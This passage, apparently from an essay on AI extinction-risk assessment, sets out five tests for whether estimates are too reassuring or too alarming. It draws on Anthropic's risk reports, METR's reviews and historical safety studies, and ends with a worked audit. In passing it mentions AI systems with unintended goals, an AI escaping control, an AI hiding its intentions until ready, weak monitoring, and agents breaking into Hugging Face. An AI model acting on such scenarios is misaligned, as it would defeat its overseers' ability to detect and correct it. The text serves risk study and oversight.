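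A narrower range could still mislead if the panel produced it by leaving out estimates its members disagreed on. Suppose the panel replaced "0.1% to 30%" with "1% to 10%". An official who used the middle of each range would cut the estimated risk from about 15% to 5.5%. The lower estimate would be justified if new evidence had ruled out the high figures, but too reassuring if the panel had dropped them only to reach agreement.

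The second effect may matter more for AI, because many officials start out sceptical. An official who puts the risk at 0.1% can easily ignore a range of 0.1% to 30%, which includes that figure. A well-supported range of 1% to 10% excludes it, so the official would have to raise their estimate or explain why the panel was wrong.

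## How can an assessment be tested for being too reassuring?

An official who receives a panel's range of 1% to 10% can't tell from the numbers whether the panel found new evidence or left out the estimates its members disagreed about. The same is true of a single figure from an AI company or a think tank. Five tests can help, and each can also reveal when an assessment is too alarming.

### Ask outsiders what the list leaves out

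Most assessments start from a list of pathways. People who see a list tend to overlook what is missing from it, and assessors may be especially prone to this because they have spent the most time looking at their own list.

To run this test, the assessors first write down the probability they have left for "everything else". Someone then tells people from other fields which outcome and period the assessment covers, and asks each to list possible pathways without seeing the assessors' list. An epidemiologist, a farmer and a power grid engineer would probably think of different things. The assessors then give each new pathway a probability, with a reason.

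Suppose the assessors left 0.05% for all pathways not on their list, and an outsider then suggests one that they decide deserves 0.2%. That counts heavily against the assessment, because they now give this one pathway four times the probability they had left for all unlisted pathways together. An entry of zero is too low whatever outsiders suggest. If twenty outsiders suggest only variants of pathways already on the list, the assessors have some reason to keep the entry small.

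Comparing lists from two groups that worked separately can also help estimate how many pathways both missed. Software engineers use this method to estimate how many bugs their inspectors have overlooked, and biologists use it to count fish. Suppose one group lists 12 pathways, the other lists 10, and six are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's pathways, so perhaps its 10 are about half of all the pathways there are, which would make the total about 20. The two groups named 16 between them, so about four would be missing.

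The method fails if both groups have read the same books, because their lists will then overlap heavily and look nearly complete. It also counts pathways without weighing them, so the four missing ones might all be far-fetched, or one of them might be the main danger. Outsiders can also push an estimate too high, because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. The assessors should therefore set the entry for everything else beforehand and change it only for a stated reason.

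Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three dangers: AI systems with goals that nobody intended, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the section on unintended goals, Anthropic lists "threat modeling is sufficient" among the claims it must defend, which is better than assuming that its threat modeling is complete. But the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that cyber risks are not among the report's core threats. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before the report came out. Anthropic could answer that its section on unintended goals covers part of the danger, since an AI trying to escape control would probably hack into things, but this would not address people who use AI to attack a power grid.

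### Ask for the chance of survival

The simplest version of this test randomly divides forecasters into two groups. One group estimates the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, and the other estimates the chance that it doesn't. If the first group says 1% and the second says 93%, the two answers fall 6 percentage points short of 100%, and the published 1% depends on which question the forecasters answered.

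Simple reversal may find nothing, however. The medical students who judged a heart patient's chances of living or dying gave answers that added up to 99%. A more demanding version asks how humanity would survive, using the four survival stories of Cappelen and his colleagues. Suppose an assessor has put the risk at 1% and now gives these answers, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed:

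- a 30% chance that technical obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- a 20% chance that people stop it
- an 80% chance that powerful AI has goals that spare us
- a 50% chance that people can detect and disable the systems that don't.

The chance that all four fail is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5.6%.

The assessor now has to revise either the 1% estimate or the answers behind it. Keeping the 1% without changing the other answers would mean raising the chance that powerful AI has harmless goals from 80% to 96%. Some assessors would readily defend 96%. If this assessor would not, the 1% was too reassuring by their own judgment.

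The test exposes a contradiction without showing which answer is wrong. The 5.6% might be wrong, since the list may leave out a way to survive, or the assessor may dislike saying 96%. Someone who answers both questions in one afternoon can make the answers agree by subtracting the first from 100, so the test works better with different people or a gap of several weeks. Both questions also need to be about the same outcome, since avoiding extinction until 2100 is not the same as being permanently safe by then.

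Agreement between the two answers is only weak evidence that they are right. If everyone on both panels wrongly believes that people can always switch an AI off, their answers may be perfectly consistent and still too reassuring.

### Add the chance that the analysis is wrong

Auditors can use the law of total probability to turn a risk estimate that assumes the analysis is sound into one that allows for mistakes. To do this, they also need to estimate how likely the analysis is to be sound and how large the risk would be if it weren't. An assessment looks too reassuring if the risk from possible mistakes is larger than the risk it reports, unless the assessors can explain why the auditors' estimates are too high.

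Ord and colleagues make the first number easier to estimate by splitting it into the probabilities that the theory is adequate, that the model applies the theory adequately, and that the calculations are correct. In an assessment of AI, the theory might be that AI systems will improve gradually, and the model might be a fault tree. If auditors give the theory 90%, the model 90% and the calculations 99%, the chance that all three are good enough is about 80%.

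There is some evidence on how often calculations go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff got drug doses wrong about 1% or 2% of the time, even though lives depended on them. Audits of spreadsheets in real use found errors in about 88% of them, and roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. Many such errors are harmless, but 99% confidence would still be generous for a spreadsheet that only its maker has checked. Nobody has comparable figures for theories about AGI, where a mistake would probably matter more.

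The test's weak point is that the auditor has to assume a value for the risk if the analysis is wrong. An auditor can make any assessment look reckless by choosing 20%, or approve it by choosing 0.1%. Auditors should therefore publish the result for several values.

The auditors might be mistaken too. Ord and colleagues apply this objection to themselves, using their example of a safety report that puts a risk at one in a billion when they would put it at one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their approach is misguided and the report's figure is right, the average of the two figures, weighted by those chances, is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

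### Name the warning signs in advance

Assessors who think the risk is low should be able to say what would change their minds. To test this, they write down events that could happen in the next few years, the chance of each, and what their estimate would be if it did or didn't happen. An assessor fails if they can't name an event that would change their estimate, or if a warning sign they named appears and they explain it away.

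*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way of finding good warning signs. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the chance that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot. The answers formed a tree whose branches showed what the person would believe if an event did or did not happen.

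The researchers turned the events into 75 questions precise enough to have a definite answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their views. An event scored well only if it was both plausible and informative. A robot army marching on Washington would change most people's minds, but it would score close to zero because hardly anyone expects it to happen.

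| Possible event | Score, as a share of the highest possible |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.3% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, votes, movement, internet access, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 3.6% |
| A question about revenue from deep learning, the main technique behind today's AI (by 2030) | 1.7% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million (by 2050) | 1.6% |
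| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible (by 2030) | 1.4% |
| Best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites | 0.3% |

Among questions that would have answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The popular questions tended to concern how fast AI was advancing, while the interviews produced more questions about whether AI was doing harm or had the goals its makers wanted. These figures are uncertain because they rest on eight people's quick guesses about very small probabilities. Even if the figures are accurate, the best question scored only 6% of the maximum, so an assessor could track the most informative events and still learn little about extinction.

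An event may also change estimates in an unexpected direction. The experts in the interview study, whose average estimate of extinction was 17%, thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had deprived people of money or votes than if they hadn't. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the concerned participants would have become less worried after a series of disasters in which AI killed many people, mostly because they expected governments to respond. These were different events, and only four to six experts answered each question in the interview study. But assessors should say beforehand whether a disaster would raise or lower their estimate, so that they can't later cite it as proof of whatever they already believed.

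People can also argue about whether a warning sign has appeared. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

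The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold works better if whoever sets it states beforehand how to measure it, how uncertain the measurement is, and what happens if the result is inconclusive.

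A lack of warning signs is reassuring only if the danger would have produced them, and an AI system capable of taking over might hide its intentions until it was ready.

Warning signs can also come from theory. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a RAND publication, derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems, which are used to work out, for example, whether a newly arrived species will spread or die out. An indicator taken from a model doesn't depend on what a particular expert finds alarming. But if AI systems don't behave enough like the populations in the model, a threshold taken from ecology could give false comfort or a false alarm.

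### Let independent reviewers see the unpublished evidence

An AI company has evidence about its systems that the public hasn't seen. Reviewers with access to this evidence can ask whether they would draw the same conclusion as the company, and whether the published part fairly represents the whole. If the answer to either question is no, that counts against the assessment.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in this way. For its review of the one on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated AI research posed a "very low" catastrophic risk. METR then wrote an updated review, expecting changes to the report, so this kind of test can lead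 a company to revise its assessment.

In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented one.

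They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's agreement that the risk was low does little to support a "low" rating for more capable models, because the risk may rise with capability. A bus with bad brakes is fairly safe at walking pace, and an inspector who passes it may be right, but the passengers should know that they are safe because the bus is slow. If Anthropic gave its next models the same rating with the same arguments, the assessment could be too reassuring even though the August rating was not.

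The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A veto can mislead the public even if the company leaves published reviews unaltered, because people cannot read any reviews it blocks.

METR has since gained better access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. They also got company computers and office space, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

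The company being assessed can still remove confidential information. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it was trying to keep out information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a respectable reason, and the cuts may even make the world safer, but they leave readers with the verdict and little of the evidence. Readers also can't assume that anyone else would have reached the same verdict, because METR says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

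Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants reviewers to find new evidence instead and publish as much of it as they can. Readers could then judge the reviewers as well as the company, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly reviewers. This scrutiny would also apply to reviewers like Cotra, who worked on METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

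In September, before the October reviews, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly answered no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI laboratories. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The critical passages in METR's reviews show that its staff will criticise Anthropic in public, but not that they would be as willing to say that a model about to earn billions of dollars is too dangerous to release.

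Assigning people to challenge an assessment can partly guard against false reassurance. Ord and colleagues suggest a "blue" team that tries to assess a risk objectively and a "red" team of devil's advocates that tries to demonstrate the danger, with each criticising the other in turn. If the red team can't make a convincing case, that gives better grounds for comfort than a reviewer who wasn't looking for one. But a clever team can make almost anything sound dangerous, so an audit of AI risk should also have a team that argues the estimate is too high.

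People who raise the alarm can face the same kind of review. An employee who leaves an AI company and warns of extinction may have seen evidence that the public has not, or may have drawn a gloomier conclusion from roughly the same evidence. A reviewer who can read the internal documents could find out which.

### Three assessments from other fields

The record of other technologies gives some idea of whether such tests find real mistakes, although a bad assessment is easier to spot once the outcome is known.

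In 1975 the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees and other methods to estimate the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group reported that the methods were basically sound but that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The study might have missed some types of accident, and it dealt poorly with single causes that disable several safety systems at once. But it had also often made cautious assumptions, and it could not account for operators who improvise their way out of trouble.

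In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident is weak evidence that the study's estimate of a one in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor-year was wrong, although it made the study look far too reassuring. American power reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, and if the estimate were right for all of them, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be about one in five. The review had found that the study was too confident in its estimate, which does not mean the estimate was too low.

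The Space Shuttle is a clearer case. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. NASA flew 135 missions in all and lost two Shuttles. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million on the managers' figure and about 39% on the engineers'.

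Allowing for the chance that the managers were wrong would have exposed the problem before the first launch. An auditor who was 90% sure that the managers were right, and otherwise accepted the engineers' figure, would have estimated the risk at about one in 1,000. That is a hundred times the managers' estimate, but still roughly fifteen times lower than the actual rate of losses. Feynman got closer by talking to the engineers, whose view had not shaped the official figure. Reviewers of an AI company could likewise ask its technical staff in private for their own estimates and compare them with the published one.

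In 1976, American officials made the opposite mistake and overstated the threat from swine flu. In February, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died from a virus that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Specialists told the government that an epidemic was possible. After their warning had passed up through the health department, its secretary wrote that projections showed the virus would kill a million Americans that year. The government decided to vaccinate the entire population and reached more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and officials halted the programme in December after the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness in about one in 100,000 recipients.

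A real 10% risk would usually have come to nothing, so the lack of an epidemic doesn't prove that the assessment was too alarming. The mistake was turning "possible" into "will" without new evidence. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who examined the episode for a later health secretary, criticised officials for not preparing to reconsider. Some scientists had suggested making the vaccine, storing it, and giving it to people only if the virus appeared elsewhere, which it never did. Under that plan, officials would have chosen a warning sign in advance.

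### One audit, worked through

Suppose, with invented figures, that a research group has studied three pathways and published a 0.1% risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. When auditors ask outsiders what is missing, the group concedes that all the other pathways together carry a 0.5% risk, which raises its estimate to 0.6%.

The auditors then trust the analysis at 80%. If it is wrong, they would put the risk at 5%. They take that number from the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, although the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment. The estimate becomes

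0.8 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 5% = 0.48% + 1% ≈ 1.5%.

More trusting auditors might give the analysis 95% and put the risk at 1% if it is wrong. They would get

0.95 × 0.6% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.57% + 0.05% ≈ 0.6%,

which leaves the group's revised figure almost unchanged. The table gives the result for other choices.

| Trust in the analysis | Risk if wrong: 1% | Risk if wrong: 5% | Risk if wrong: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
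| 95% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 10.3% |

All four inputs involve judgement, but to different degrees. The 0.1% for the listed pathways has the most evidence behind it, such as the number of warheads and how much farmland they could ruin. The level of trust can draw on how often similar analyses contain mistakes. The 0.5% for other pathways rests on little more than what the outsiders thought of, and the risk if the analysis is wrong rests mainly on other people's opinions. That last risk also affects the estimate most. If it is 1%, cutting trust from 95% to 50% hardly changes the estimate, but if it is 20%, the same cut raises the estimate more than sixfold.

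The published 0.1% was too reassuring whichever row and column the reader prefers, because the group itself now accepts another 0.5%. Whether 0.6% is also too reassuring depends on the auditors' choices. They may also have counted one doubt twice. If they picked 5% largely because the group might have missed a pathway, they should leave out the separate 0.5%, which gives

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%.

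The remaining tests can help choose between these results. Suppose the group gives a 10% chance that by 2035 developers will have to destroy an AI that has tried to seize power, and says that this would raise its estimate to 10%. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 10%, or 1%, so the group can't consistently hold an estimate of 0.6%, though it could hold 1.5%. Suppose also that a separate panel gives humanity a 98% chance of surviving AI. The remaining 2% is slightly closer to 1.5% than to 0.6%. Reviewers then read the unpublished evidence and find that the safeguards are weaker than the group had assumed. If this cuts the auditors' trust from 80% to 60%, the estimate rises to about 2.4%. If the safeguards had been stronger than expected, trust would have risen and the estimate would have fallen.

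Now suppose another group puts the risk at 90% because it believes humanity can survive only by learning to give AI the right goals, which it thinks has a 10% chance of success. Auditors ask outsiders for other ways to survive, and the outsiders suggest a worldwide ban, a long technical plateau, and rival AI systems that keep one another in check. The group decides that if its own hope fails, there is a 20% chance that at least one of these would save humanity, so its estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The table shows the same steps for both groups.

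| | Reassuring group | Alarmed group |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 0.1% | 90% |
| After adding what the list left out | 0.6% | 72% |
| With 80% trust, and 5% if wrong | 1.5% | 59% |
| With 95% trust, and 1% if wrong | 0.6% | 68% |

The alarmed group should also say what would reassure it. Suppose it gives an even chance that by 2035 researchers will have a reliable way to check an AI's goals, and says that this would lower its estimate to 40%. Even if extinction were certain without such a method, the present estimate could be no higher than

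0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 100% = 70%.

The group's figures of 90% and 72% are both too high by its own account, but 59% could be consistent with it. If its members say that nothing could happen by 2035 to lower their estimate, they fail the test, as does a sceptic who can't imagine being worried.

The two groups' estimates started 900-fold apart, and with 80% trust in each analysis they end up about 40-fold apart. The auditors caused some of that convergence by assuming the same 5% for both groups if the analysis was wrong. With no trust in either analysis, both estimates would be 5%.
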